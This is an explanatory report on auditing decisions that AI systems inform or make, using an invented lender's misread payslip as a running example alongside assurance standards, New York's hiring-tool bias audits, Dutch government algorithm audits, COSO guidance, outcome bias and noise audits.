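# Auditing AI-influenced decisions: how good they are and who owns them

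## What does it mean to audit an AI-influenced decision?

An AI-influenced decision is a choice that affects someone and that an AI system informed, recommended, made or carried out. Examples include a bank refusing a loan after a model has scored the applicant, an insurer paying a claim based on a software assessment, and a marketplace closing a seller's account after an automated fraud alert. In an audit, someone independent uses evidence to compare a thing with a stated standard and reports a conclusion. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically of compliance with standards fixed in advance.

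The auditor of an AI-influenced decision examines what the organisation did to the applicant, claimant or seller, and considers the software as far as it shaped those actions. Most writing on AI audits focuses instead on the AI system. For example, *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a definition from a recent MIT Press book that covers claims, expectations and standards "pertaining to an AI system".

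### One loan application

An invented lender will serve as the running example. It makes personal loans, and each application passes through four steps:

1. A document-reading model extracts the applicant's income from payslips and bank statements.
2. An outside vendor supplies a credit score.
3. An agent built on a language model (software that can work through several steps by itself) gathers the file, applies the lender's credit policy and drafts "approve" or "decline" with reasons.
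4. An underwriter, the employee who approves loans, reads the draft and signs.

The whole sequence of data sources, AI systems, business rules and people is called a decision chain. The vendor is an AI provider, and the lender is the deployer because it uses the systems to make decisions. Banks and credit unions already use generative AI for credit and underwriting analysis, according to *COSO Releases Roadmap for Governing Generative AI*, a briefing from the accounting firm Doeren Mayhew.

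Suppose an applicant earns $2,000 every two weeks, which is $52,000 a year or about $4,333 a month. The document model misreads the payslip as monthly and records an income of $2,000 a month. The applicant's debt payments are $900 a month, which is 21% of the true income but 45% of the recorded one, and the lender refuses anyone above 40%. The agent drafts "decline" with the debt ratio as the reason, and the underwriter signs it.

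The agent applied the policy correctly to the income figure it had, but nobody questioned the figure. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from a body sponsored by five American accounting and audit associations, recommends that controls (procedures meant to prevent, detect or correct errors) treat the outputs of generative AI as claims that need validating. The guidance also sorts AI uses by what they do, from extracting data through forecasting to coordinating whole workflows, so that an organisation can see where an error starts and how far downstream it could travel. In this case, the error started when the income figure was extracted and carried through to the refusal letter.

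### Model, recommendation and decision

A model turns inputs into an output, such as an income figure or a score. A recommendation is what an AI system proposes, here the draft "decline". The decision is what the lender then does. A credit score alone is not a recommendation, because each lender sets its own cut-off and 640 can mean approval at one and refusal at another.

Quality at one of these levels does not guarantee quality at the next. If the underwriter had opened the payslip, noticed the pay period and approved the loan, a bad recommendation would have led to a good decision. Departing from the recommendation in this way is called an override, and the person who can do it is the reviewer. An override can also make a decision worse, as when a reviewer rejects a sound "approve" on a hunch. And the document model might read 99 payslips in 100 correctly but still have misread this applicant's.

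How much the AI contributed also varies. The four degrees below are a working scheme; they do not come from a published standard.

| Degree of influence | What the AI system does | What it would look like at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies a fact or an estimate | The underwriter sees the income figure and the score, and makes up their own mind |
| Recommends | Puts forward a particular choice, which has no effect until a person adopts it | The agent drafts "decline" and the file waits for a signature |
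| Decides unless stopped | Makes a choice that takes effect unless a person steps in | Drafts go out to applicants at five o'clock unless the underwriter pulls one |
| Decides and acts | Makes the choice and carries it out, so that people can only reverse it afterwards | The agent sends the refusal or releases the money |

A quick way to tell whether a system "recommends" or "decides unless stopped" is to ask whether applicants would still get answers if the reviewer did nothing all day. If the files would pile up instead, the system only recommends.

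One chain can contain more than one degree of AI influence. At the lender, the document model informs and the agent recommends. Practice can also differ from the written procedure. If underwriters sign every draft within seconds of opening it, the agent's role is close to "decides unless stopped", even if the procedure describes it as a recommendation. An auditor should classify the chain by what people did, which takes more work than reading the procedure manual.

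### What an audit consists of

Accountants worked out the structure of an independent examination long before anyone applied it to AI. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. Assurance means an independent conclusion, backed by evidence and given with a stated level of confidence, that something meets its criteria. The framework that accompanies the standard lists five elements: three separate parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report.

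The three parties are the practitioner (the auditor), the responsible party (here the lender, which answers for the subject matter) and the intended users, who will rely on the report. The intended users might include a regulator or an investor who buys the loans. The lender can be an intended user, but not the only one. If the report has many potential readers with diverse interests, the framework allows the auditor to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant common interests, so refused applicants may well be excluded.

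The subject matter has to be specific enough for an auditor to identify and measure consistently. "All personal-loan refusals signed between January and June" would qualify, but "our lending" is too loose. The framework's examples include compliance with regulation and human resource practices, so decisions are a reasonable fit. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, suggests the decision outputs of a hiring algorithm as a possible subject. Brown's firm sells AI audits and so has an interest in the answer, but the standard's wording does seem to allow it.

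Criteria are the stated standard against which the auditor judges the thing audited. The IAASB requires them to have five qualities:

- relevance, meaning that the results help the users of the report make decisions;
- completeness, meaning that they leave out no factor likely to affect those decisions;
- reliability, meaning that different auditors in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results;
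- neutrality, meaning freedom from bias;
- understandability to the intended users.

Auditors cannot test vague expectations. Brown points out that nobody can audit the claim that a system "is fair", but an auditor can check whether selection rates across demographic groups stay within a defined tolerance. At the lender, "underwriters exercise sound judgment" would also be too vague, but two auditors checking the same file could expect to agree on whether "the income figure matches the applicant's documents, and the stated reason for refusal follows from the credit policy". The choice of criteria can also change the result. In an example from the IAASB's framework, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases.

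Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The framework describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive". It also allows for some evidence being missing, for instance because of a document retention policy or inadequate information systems. A lender that keeps the signed refusal but deletes the agent's draft has lost some of the evidence.

The work can take two forms. In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor does the measuring. For example, the lender might state that 97% of its refusals followed policy, and the auditor would test that statement. In a direct engagement, the auditor goes through the refusals and measures how many followed policy. The difference matters in practice for decisions because many lenders will have no such figure for an auditor to test.

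### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors can be wrong, and the level of assurance indicates how much of that risk remains. ISAE 3000 defines engagement risk as the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information examined is materially misstated. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is serious enough to affect what a reader would do.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. At the lender, it might read, "In our opinion, the refusals complied in all material respects with the credit policy." The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires this level for the yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and describes it as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence.

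For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts more risk than for reasonable assurance. The conclusion takes a negative form, such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the refusals broke the policy." This is a good deal weaker than stating that the refusals followed the policy. An auditor giving reasonable assurance has to evaluate the design of the relevant controls and do more than ask staff to confirm that they exist. To rely on a control, such as the underwriter's check of the payslip, the auditor also needs evidence that it worked. Limited assurance has no such general requirement. The level of assurance can also range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so two limited-assurance reports can rest on very different amounts of work.

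A lender whose records are too poor for reasonable assurance cannot settle for limited assurance, because the IAASB does not accept an inability to get the evidence as a reason for switching. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are also unsuitable for the other. Because the agent's drafts are gone, the auditor may have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

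The 2013 standard still applies to assurance on subjects other than historical financial information and sustainability, as the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms. Narrow amendments on the use of outside experts (IAASB, 2026) apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The board's new guides on AI, described in the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, cover the AI tools that auditors themselves use, so for now anyone assuring a client's AI-influenced decisions works from the general 2013 standard.

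### Internal and external auditors

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, as employees or contractors. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024), from the Institute of Internal Auditors, defines their work as "independent, objective assurance and advisory service", and allows them to give either level of assurance. Independence here means freedom from conditions that could bias the work. It does not require coming from outside, but it does rule out marking one's own homework. If the team that built the lender's agent checks its drafts, Diakopoulos would call that an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise and keep the word audit for a unit with real independence and power. (Accountants use "assurance" almost the other way round, which causes some confusion between the two fields.)

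Outsiders tend to distrust internal audits of AI. Verma and colleagues attribute this partly to organisations running these audits in different ways and partly to their rarely sharing the results externally. External auditors are more credible but may not examine a system until it has been in use for some time and harm has spread.

Auditors also depend on others for access. The European Commission requires the platforms covered by its rules to explain how their algorithmic systems interact and, where the audit needs it, to help auditors get data held by contractors. It also tells platforms to check whether a prospective auditor has sold them related services, including one-off tests of a content moderation system. When a lender hires an auditor outside such a regime, the auditor gets only the access the contract provides, which may not include the inner workings of the vendor's score.

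### Owning a decision

An auditor needs to distinguish several meanings of "responsible". One is causing the outcome, which software can do as easily as a person. Here, the misread payslip caused the mistaken refusal. Another is being legally liable, which statutes and courts determine. A third is being blamed, and people would probably blame the underwriter, who signed the file.

Ownership is different from all of these, and it should be assigned before anything goes wrong. A decision owner is the person or body with the authority to change how a decision is made and the duty to answer for it. At the lender this might be the head of consumer credit, who can change the 40% ceiling, require a second look at payslips or remove the agent from the process, and who has to explain the refusals to the board. The underwriter can override a single draft but cannot make any of those changes.

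COSO asks for a similar pairing of authority and accountability, but for each AI tool. A lender could follow that advice by assigning one manager to the document model, another to the vendor's score and a third to the agent, and still have nobody who owns the refusal. Naming the responsible party for an assurance engagement doesn't settle who owns it either, because that party may be the lender as a whole.

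The duty to answer must be owed to someone. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes accountability to a forum, such as a board, a regulator or an electorate, that has the power to demand information about what someone did, discuss it with them and impose a sanction. Kun argues that there is no accountability without the power to sanction. On that view, a head of credit who writes a quarterly memo that nobody can act on does not really own the refusals. An audit can give the forum information, but as Diakopoulos notes, it is up to others to use it.

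An auditor reviewing the refused application would ask the lender whether the decision was good, who owned it, and whether the chain that produced it is reliable. The decision was not good by the lender's own policy, since the applicant's true debt ratio was about half the ceiling, though the policy itself may be a poor standard. The signature doesn't establish who owned the decision, and a list of tool owners may not either. One misread payslip is also too little evidence to judge the chain's reliability. The model might make an error once in ten thousand files, or it might get every applicant with fortnightly pay wrong, with an underwriter signing each time.

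## What do audits that count models or test accuracy miss?

Four kinds of AI audit are common, and the lender could commission all of them without anyone reopening the refused application.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor does | What the lender would get |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists the AI systems in use, with their purposes and owners | A register with entries for the document model, the vendor's score and the agent |
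| Accuracy or validation test | Compares a system's outputs with known answers | A figure, such as 99 payslips in 100 read correctly |
| Bias audit | Compares outcomes across groups, such as men and women | A ratio of approval rates |
| Management-system certificate | Checks that the organisation has policies, roles and reviews for AI, and follows them | A certificate of conformity with a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 |

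An auditor can do any of this well and still not know whether the lender turned away the right people.

### Counting the systems

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, asked 70 public bodies what AI they used. They listed 433 systems, past and present, of which 167 were still experiments. The bodies had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public algorithm register. These figures would be useful to a parliament, but they rely on what the bodies reported about themselves, and the court concluded that the bodies had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

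New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to a City & State (2026) article on a state audit of the city. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are using more AI or reporting it more fully, and readers can't tell which from the count alone.

Even a complete inventory counts systems, which are the wrong unit for judging decisions. One entry may be a system that drafts a dozen memos a year, and another may be a system that settles thousands of benefit claims a day. At the lender, a single refusal depends on three entries. The inventory could list a named owner and a sensible purpose for all three and still not show the misread payslip.

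### Testing accuracy

Suppose the lender tests its agent on 1,000 applications for which it knows the right answer, and the agent's draft is right in 900. The underwriter overrides 80 of the drafts, spoiling 50 that were right and fixing 30 that were wrong. The lender ends up with 900 − 50 + 30 = 880 right decisions. The agent's accuracy is 90%, but the accuracy of the lender's final decisions is 88%.

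The gap could be much wider, in either direction. Only 820 of the final decisions would be right if all 80 overridden drafts had been right, and 980 would be if all 80 had been wrong. So with 80 overrides, a 90% accurate agent could lead to anywhere from 82% to 98% right decisions, and further testing of the agent won't narrow that range.

Averages can also hide a group of people for whom the system always fails. If 40 of the 1,000 applicants are paid fortnightly, and the document model misreads their payslips and nobody else's, it is still 96% accurate. COSO describes a similar pattern at a legal team that used generative AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. Accuracy was high on clean PDFs but dropped sharply on scanned faxes.

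A harder problem arises when a system accurately predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan documented the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care meant for those with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, which were used as a stand-in for need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

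Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores qualified them for automatic enrolment. The researchers then simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. Because that figure is simulated and depends on using chronic conditions to measure illness, it is not an exact count of wronged patients. Still, the algorithm would have scored well on a validation test against the following year's bills.

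### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, and must also post the results and notify candidates.

The auditor's main product is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which a tool selects people from one race or gender category, divided by the highest rate of any category. If a tool passes 80 of 200 men (40%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.75. The four-fifths rule, a convention in American employment law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

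An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the selected people could do the job. A tool that picked candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1.0. The ratio may not even describe the employer's own hiring, because the rules let employers pool their data with that of other companies that use the same vendor's model. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. It is therefore doubtful that two auditors would reach consistent results, and consistency is one of the IAASB's tests of suitable criteria.

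*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 candidate notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so results may differ in other parts of the job market.

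The study does not conclude that employers are disobeying the law en masse, though it looks that way. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has kept its audit private. The study's title refers to this uncertainty. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

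An auditor of decisions would want to establish, among the first things, how much weight a recommendation carries. Under the New York law, that weight determines only whether an audit happens, and the employer assesses it without anyone checking.

The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but pointed out that publishing them could help a plaintiff or a federal regulator.

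In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed how the city had enforced the law and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff went through the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and the public posting, write Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their consultancy sells such audits.)

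The state's auditors also rang the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply. The department had also chosen the 32 companies it checked from lists of employers that had already posted audits, so it could not have caught any that posted nothing. The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and cited a lack of resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to research why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody has complained about.

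The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read policies and checked audit reports, but did not look at hiring decisions, according to Timko and Schmidt's account of the staff's methods. Nobody had asked whether the tools led employers to reject people they should have hired, even after two years of audits and an audit of how the city policed them.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) published a framework for assessing algorithms on governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT controls (such as who can log in and whether backups exist) and ethics, which covers much more than a ratio. The following year it applied the framework to nine algorithms that government bodies were using and published the full results in *Algoritmes getoetst* under its Dutch name (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022). The court chose algorithms with a large effect on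 people and a high risk of misuse, so the results do not represent the government as a whole.

In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit passed an algorithm if the organisation had taken measures against the risk on every important element of the audit framework, and failed it if a high risk remained on even one. Three of the nine passed: a decision tree that helps to judge whether people are medically fit to drive, a system that matches traffic fines to names and addresses, and one that alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments. Among the six that failed, those used for rent benefits, state pensions and a COVID-19 subsidy for businesses had problems mainly with IT controls. For example, the responsible bodies could not adequately show that only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its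 data. The police, the migration directorate and the passport agency each had several shortcomings. The passport agency had outsourced its system for judging photographs and could not check for itself that the system worked correctly.

A pass meant that an organisation had its risks under control, not that the right people kept their driving licences. The audit of the business subsidy shows the difference. The algorithm compared each application with other government data, such as tax returns. It approved low-risk applications automatically, and the money arrived within five days. High-risk applications went to an official, who decided whether to approve them. The agency used its experience to improve later versions, but it had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. The Algemene Rekenkamer wrote that this left unanswered whether the agency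 had rightly granted or refused these applications. Yet the algorithm failed the audit mainly because of its IT controls. Tighter access rights would have fixed much of that problem without showing whether the subsidy had gone to the right businesses.

The court has continued to audit algorithms, examining three in its yearly audit of the ministries, according to a letter to parliament from state secretary Szabó (2025). In May 2026 the court reported on iTrechter, a police system that searches sensor data, such as number plates read by roadside cameras, for patterns that suggest crime. When a passing car fits a profile, the system produces a "hit", and officers decide from experience whether to act on it. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks and concludes that the police controlled most of them well or partly.

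But the police did not track what the hits led to for the highway team in the study, so nobody could establish how many hits the officers had followed up or how many of those had produced a result. The court noted that profiles can lead officers to stop people wrongly and to check some groups too often. The Algemene Rekenkamer's written answers to parliament, *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026), add that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking profile falls more heavily on one group. So a system can do reasonably well on a long list of risks even though its users cannot show that it helps them stop the right cars.

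### Certificates and the COSO guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside body can then certify that the organisation meets these requirements. At the lender, a certifier might check for a document model testing procedure and records of the tests. It might open a few loan files to see whether staff followed the procedure, but it would not judge whether the applicants deserved their loans.

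COSO's guidance on generative AI is also about management, although it does not lead to a certificate. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* dates its release to 23 February 2026. COSO is best known for a 2013 framework that companies use to design and assess their internal controls, and the new text applies that framework's five components and 17 principles to generative AI. The authors are three academics, an employee of the accounting firm EY and an employee of Meta. Their scheme for sorting uses of generative AI has eight capability types:

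1. extracting data from documents and other sources;
2. cleaning, transforming and combining data;
3. processing and reconciling transactions;
4. coordinating workflows, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks;
5. producing judgments, forecasts and insights;
6. monitoring activity for anomalies;
7. retrieving and summarising knowledge;
8. assisting people through chat-based tools.

The lender's document model belongs to the extraction type, and its agent belongs to both workflows and judgments. If the vendor's credit score comes from a conventional statistical model, the guidance does not cover it, though COSO notes that the principles often apply to other AI. A lender that followed the guidance literally could then leave out the credit score, which is one of the three systems behind every refusal.

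The guidance then sets out a six-step roadmap. An organisation sets up a governance structure, such as a committee drawn from several departments, and makes an inventory of its uses of generative AI, which is an improvement on listing models. It then assesses the risks, designs controls, puts them into practice and monitors them, before starting again. In COSO's example inventory, the entry for invoice extraction gives the owner, objective, data sources, model, type of deployment and importance. The guidance also advises on reliance, named owners and records.

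None of the six steps is to judge decisions, although parts of the guidance come close. COSO recommends comparing forecasts with actual results and having people review a sample of transactions for accuracy and completeness. These checks test whether the controls are in place and working, but a control can work perfectly while the decision is poor, as when an underwriter carefully enforces a badly chosen debt ceiling.

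EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* advises heads of internal audit to "anchor assurance conclusions in decision quality and governance effectiveness". Governance effectiveness fits COSO's text well, but decision quality is more EY's idea than COSO's, and the article neither defines it nor describes a way to test it. EY sells assurance and advice, so it would benefit if clients decided that more of their work needs assuring.

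Deloitte, which sells similar services, follows the text more closely. It emphasises inventories, clear ownership and continuous monitoring, and suggests tracking indicators such as the percentage of overrides. At the lender, that percentage would be 8% whether the underwriter's 80 overrides had fixed errors or caused them. EY is probably right that assurance should extend to the decisions, but neither firm's advice is enough for an auditor to assess them.

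### Why auditors still need the list and the test

An auditor cannot sample AI-influenced decisions without knowing where AI influences them. In New York, no one knew which employers used covered tools, so the researchers could count the employers that complied but could not work out what share broke the law. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Dutch text of the 2024 inventory, similarly argues that parliament can steer the government's use of AI only if it knows what that use is.

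Accuracy tests are more informative when the result is bad. If the lender's agent had been right in only 500 of 1,000 cases, and each of the underwriter's 80 overrides had corrected an error, only 580 decisions would have been right. Unless the underwriter was overriding far more drafts than that, an auditor could conclude from the test result alone that the decisions were poor. A good result doesn't show that the decisions were good, but it does rule out an inaccurate agent, which is a common cause of bad ones.

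Tests also find faults while they are still easy to fix. The legal team in COSO's example began to route doubtful faxes to people. Through quarterly monitoring, it later found that a vendor's update had made the text recognition worse, and it reversed the update within 24 hours. Basic IT controls matter too, because if an organisation doesn't know who can change its algorithm, a sample of January's decisions is weak evidence about March's.

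The lender could make its inventory much more useful by recording which decisions each system's output feeds into. An auditor who learned of the misread payslip could then find every refusal that involved the document model and start with the applicants paid every two weeks.

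## Against what standard can a decision be judged good or bad?

Suppose the lender approves an $8,000 loan to an applicant with a steady job, modest debts and a clean record. A month later her employer closes and she stops paying. But the underwriter followed the policy, and most experienced underwriters would have approved the loan too. An auditor has to choose a standard before calling this decision good or bad. The main ones are how the decision turned out, how soundly the lender made it given what it knew, whether experts agree with it, whether the lender treats like cases alike, and whether the decision follows a rule or policy.

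### Outcomes

The advantage of judging decisions by their outcomes is that people can count outcomes. The lender can wait a year and see who repaid. But luck affects every loan. If each approved applicant has a 5% chance of defaulting, about 50 of 1,000 well-judged loans will go bad, even though the underwriters handled those 50 the same way as the rest. Bad decisions can also end well. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) gives the example of a drunk driver who gets home without an accident.

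The distinction between a good decision and a good outcome is basic to decision analysis, a field that takes an engineering approach to difficult choices. Ron Howard, the Stanford professor who pioneered the field, told Stanford Engineering that nobody can judge a decision by its outcome.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when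 told that the man died. They had all the relevant information the physician had, so the result gave them no reason to rate his thinking differently.

Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. This average may understate the bias, because each student saw both versions of a case and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Some of Baron and Hershey's five experiments used monetary gambles, and in those, students even judged a choice more favorably when the option the person had turned down did badly.

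Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when the surgery succeeded than when it failed, a large gap. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error. So an auditor can't rely on reviewers to ignore the outcome, and should hide it from them.

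Outcomes are still useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is reasonable grounds for suspicion when the person judging the decision does not know what the decision-maker knew. The outcomes of many similar decisions can also show whether the decision-maker estimated the probabilities correctly. An auditor can learn almost nothing from one default, but if 150 of the 1,000 loans default instead of 50, either the lender misjudged the risk or the economy changed. This check usually leaves out refused applicants, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

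### The process behind the decision

Alternatively, the auditor can judge how well the lender used what it knew at the time. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) compares this approach to poker, in which the correct decision is the one most likely to win, even if the probability is only 51%. That rule is too simple for lending, because the wins and losses differ in size. Suppose an $8,000 loan earns the lender $500 if the applicant repays and loses the full amount otherwise, and the applicant has a 90% chance of repaying. Repayment is the most likely result, but the average result is 0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $8,000 = −$350. Approving the loan would be a bad decision even if this applicant went on to repay it.

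Spetzler and colleagues list six requirements for a good decision:

1. an appropriate frame, meaning the right problem with the right scope;
2. creative alternatives;
3. clear values and trade-offs;
4. relevant and reliable information;
5. sound reasoning;
6. commitment to action.

They treat these as links in a chain, so a decision is only as good as the weakest one. They had mainly strategic business decisions in mind. For a loan application, the lender has already settled the frame, the alternatives and the trade-offs in its policy, so the auditor checks the information and the reasoning in each file. The full list is more useful for judging the policy itself. For instance, the auditor could ask whether the lender ever considered offering a smaller loan instead of refusing.

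"What the lender knew" is ambiguous in the case of the applicant with the misread payslip. Nobody at the lender knew that the income figure was wrong, but the payslip was in the file. An auditor should count information as known if the lender held it and could easily have checked it. Otherwise, a careless lender could pass by not checking its files.

The process standard can also be rather subjective. Spetzler and colleagues consider a requirement fully met once the decision-makers are satisfied that further effort would not be worth the time or expense. That may work for a management team planning its strategy, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether further effort was worthwhile.

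### Expert answers and coherent choices

An auditor could instead ask experienced underwriters what they would have done and use their answers as a key. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a study of how language models sort insurance claims, Helzner (2026) explains why such keys are hard to build. No ready-made key existed, and making one would have meant asking experts to decide every case, which is costly. The key would also have depended on which experts took part. A key made from outcomes would measure the wrong thing, as explained above. Helzner thinks an outcome-based key is defensible only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

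Disagreement among experts also limits what an auditor can conclude. If two good underwriters disagree on one file in ten, an agent that disagrees with one of them just as often may make no more mistakes than the other underwriter does. And experts who learned the job at the same lender may all overlook the same things.

Helzner's solution is to do without a key and test whether a decision-maker's choices fit together. The yardstick is expected utility, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by how probable the decision-maker thinks it is, all added up. A perfectly coherent decision-maker always picks an option with the highest total. Real ones do so only some of the time, and a number called α measures how reliably. For two options with expected utilities u₁ and u₂, the probability of choosing the first is:

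P(1) = e^(αu₁) / (e^(αu₁) + e^(αu₂))

If α is 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen. If the utilities are 0.6 and 0.5, an α of 10 means choosing the better option 73% of the time, and an α of 50 means choosing it more than 99% of the time. Helzner tried the method on two older language models, with insurance claims and with gambles, while varying the setting that controls how random their answers are. The setting had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task.

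A high α doesn't show that the decision-maker's beliefs are true. If the lender's agent mistook every fortnightly payslip for a monthly one and then weighed the resulting figures perfectly, it would score very well and still refuse the wrong people. Helzner also found that realistic amounts of data were not enough to learn much about the beliefs and values behind the choices, even when they were enough to estimate α precisely.

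### Noise audits

A simpler kind of consistency is treating like cases alike. In a noise audit, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped to popularise, several people decide the same cases without seeing one another's answers. Bias is their average error, and noise is the spread of their answers around their own average. For numerical judgments, the two add up neatly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

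Suppose five underwriters set a credit limit for the same applicant, and the right limit is $10,000. They choose $8,000, $9,000, $12,000, $13,000 and $13,000. Their average is $11,000, so the bias is $1,000. Measured in thousands of dollars, the squared errors are 4, 1, 4, 9 and 9, which average 5.4. The squared distances from the underwriters' own average are 9, 4, 1, 4 and 4, which average 4.4. The total error of 5.4 is the sum of the squared bias, 1, and the noise, 4.4. Correcting the underwriters' generosity would remove less than a fifth of the error, and getting them to agree would remove the rest.

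The auditor can calculate the 4.4 without knowing that the right limit is $10,000, so noise audits are useful even when the right answer is unknown. For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can count disagreements instead. If three underwriters approve a file and two refuse it, six of the ten possible pairs disagree. To test a language-model agent, the auditor can submit the same file several times, perhaps with the pages in a different order.

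However, a noise audit can't detect an error that everyone makes. A document model that misreads every fortnightly payslip in the same way has no noise. Software often gives more uniform answers than people do, so an organisation that replaced its underwriters with an agent might see its noise fall sharply without making better decisions.

### Conformity with a rule

A written rule is usually the easiest standard to apply, provided that the rule is precise and the auditor can establish the facts. But a decision can be correct even when it rests on a factual mistake. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that requires an applicant to be both resident and employed. Wrongly concluding that an applicant is not resident leads to a wrong refusal if the applicant is employed, but makes no difference to the decision if the applicant is unemployed.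 An auditor who checks only final decisions would miss the second mistake, though the same mistake could harm the next applicant. It is therefore better to score the factual findings and the decision separately.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to pick out the evidence that could change a decision, so that more capable models can focus their checks on it. The model did better than the six methods they compared it with and was right in 68% of test cases, which the researchers adapted from existing collections on eligibility rules and contracts. An auditor who skipped everything it marked as unimportant would probably miss some important errors.

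### Re-performing the Medicare Advantage denials

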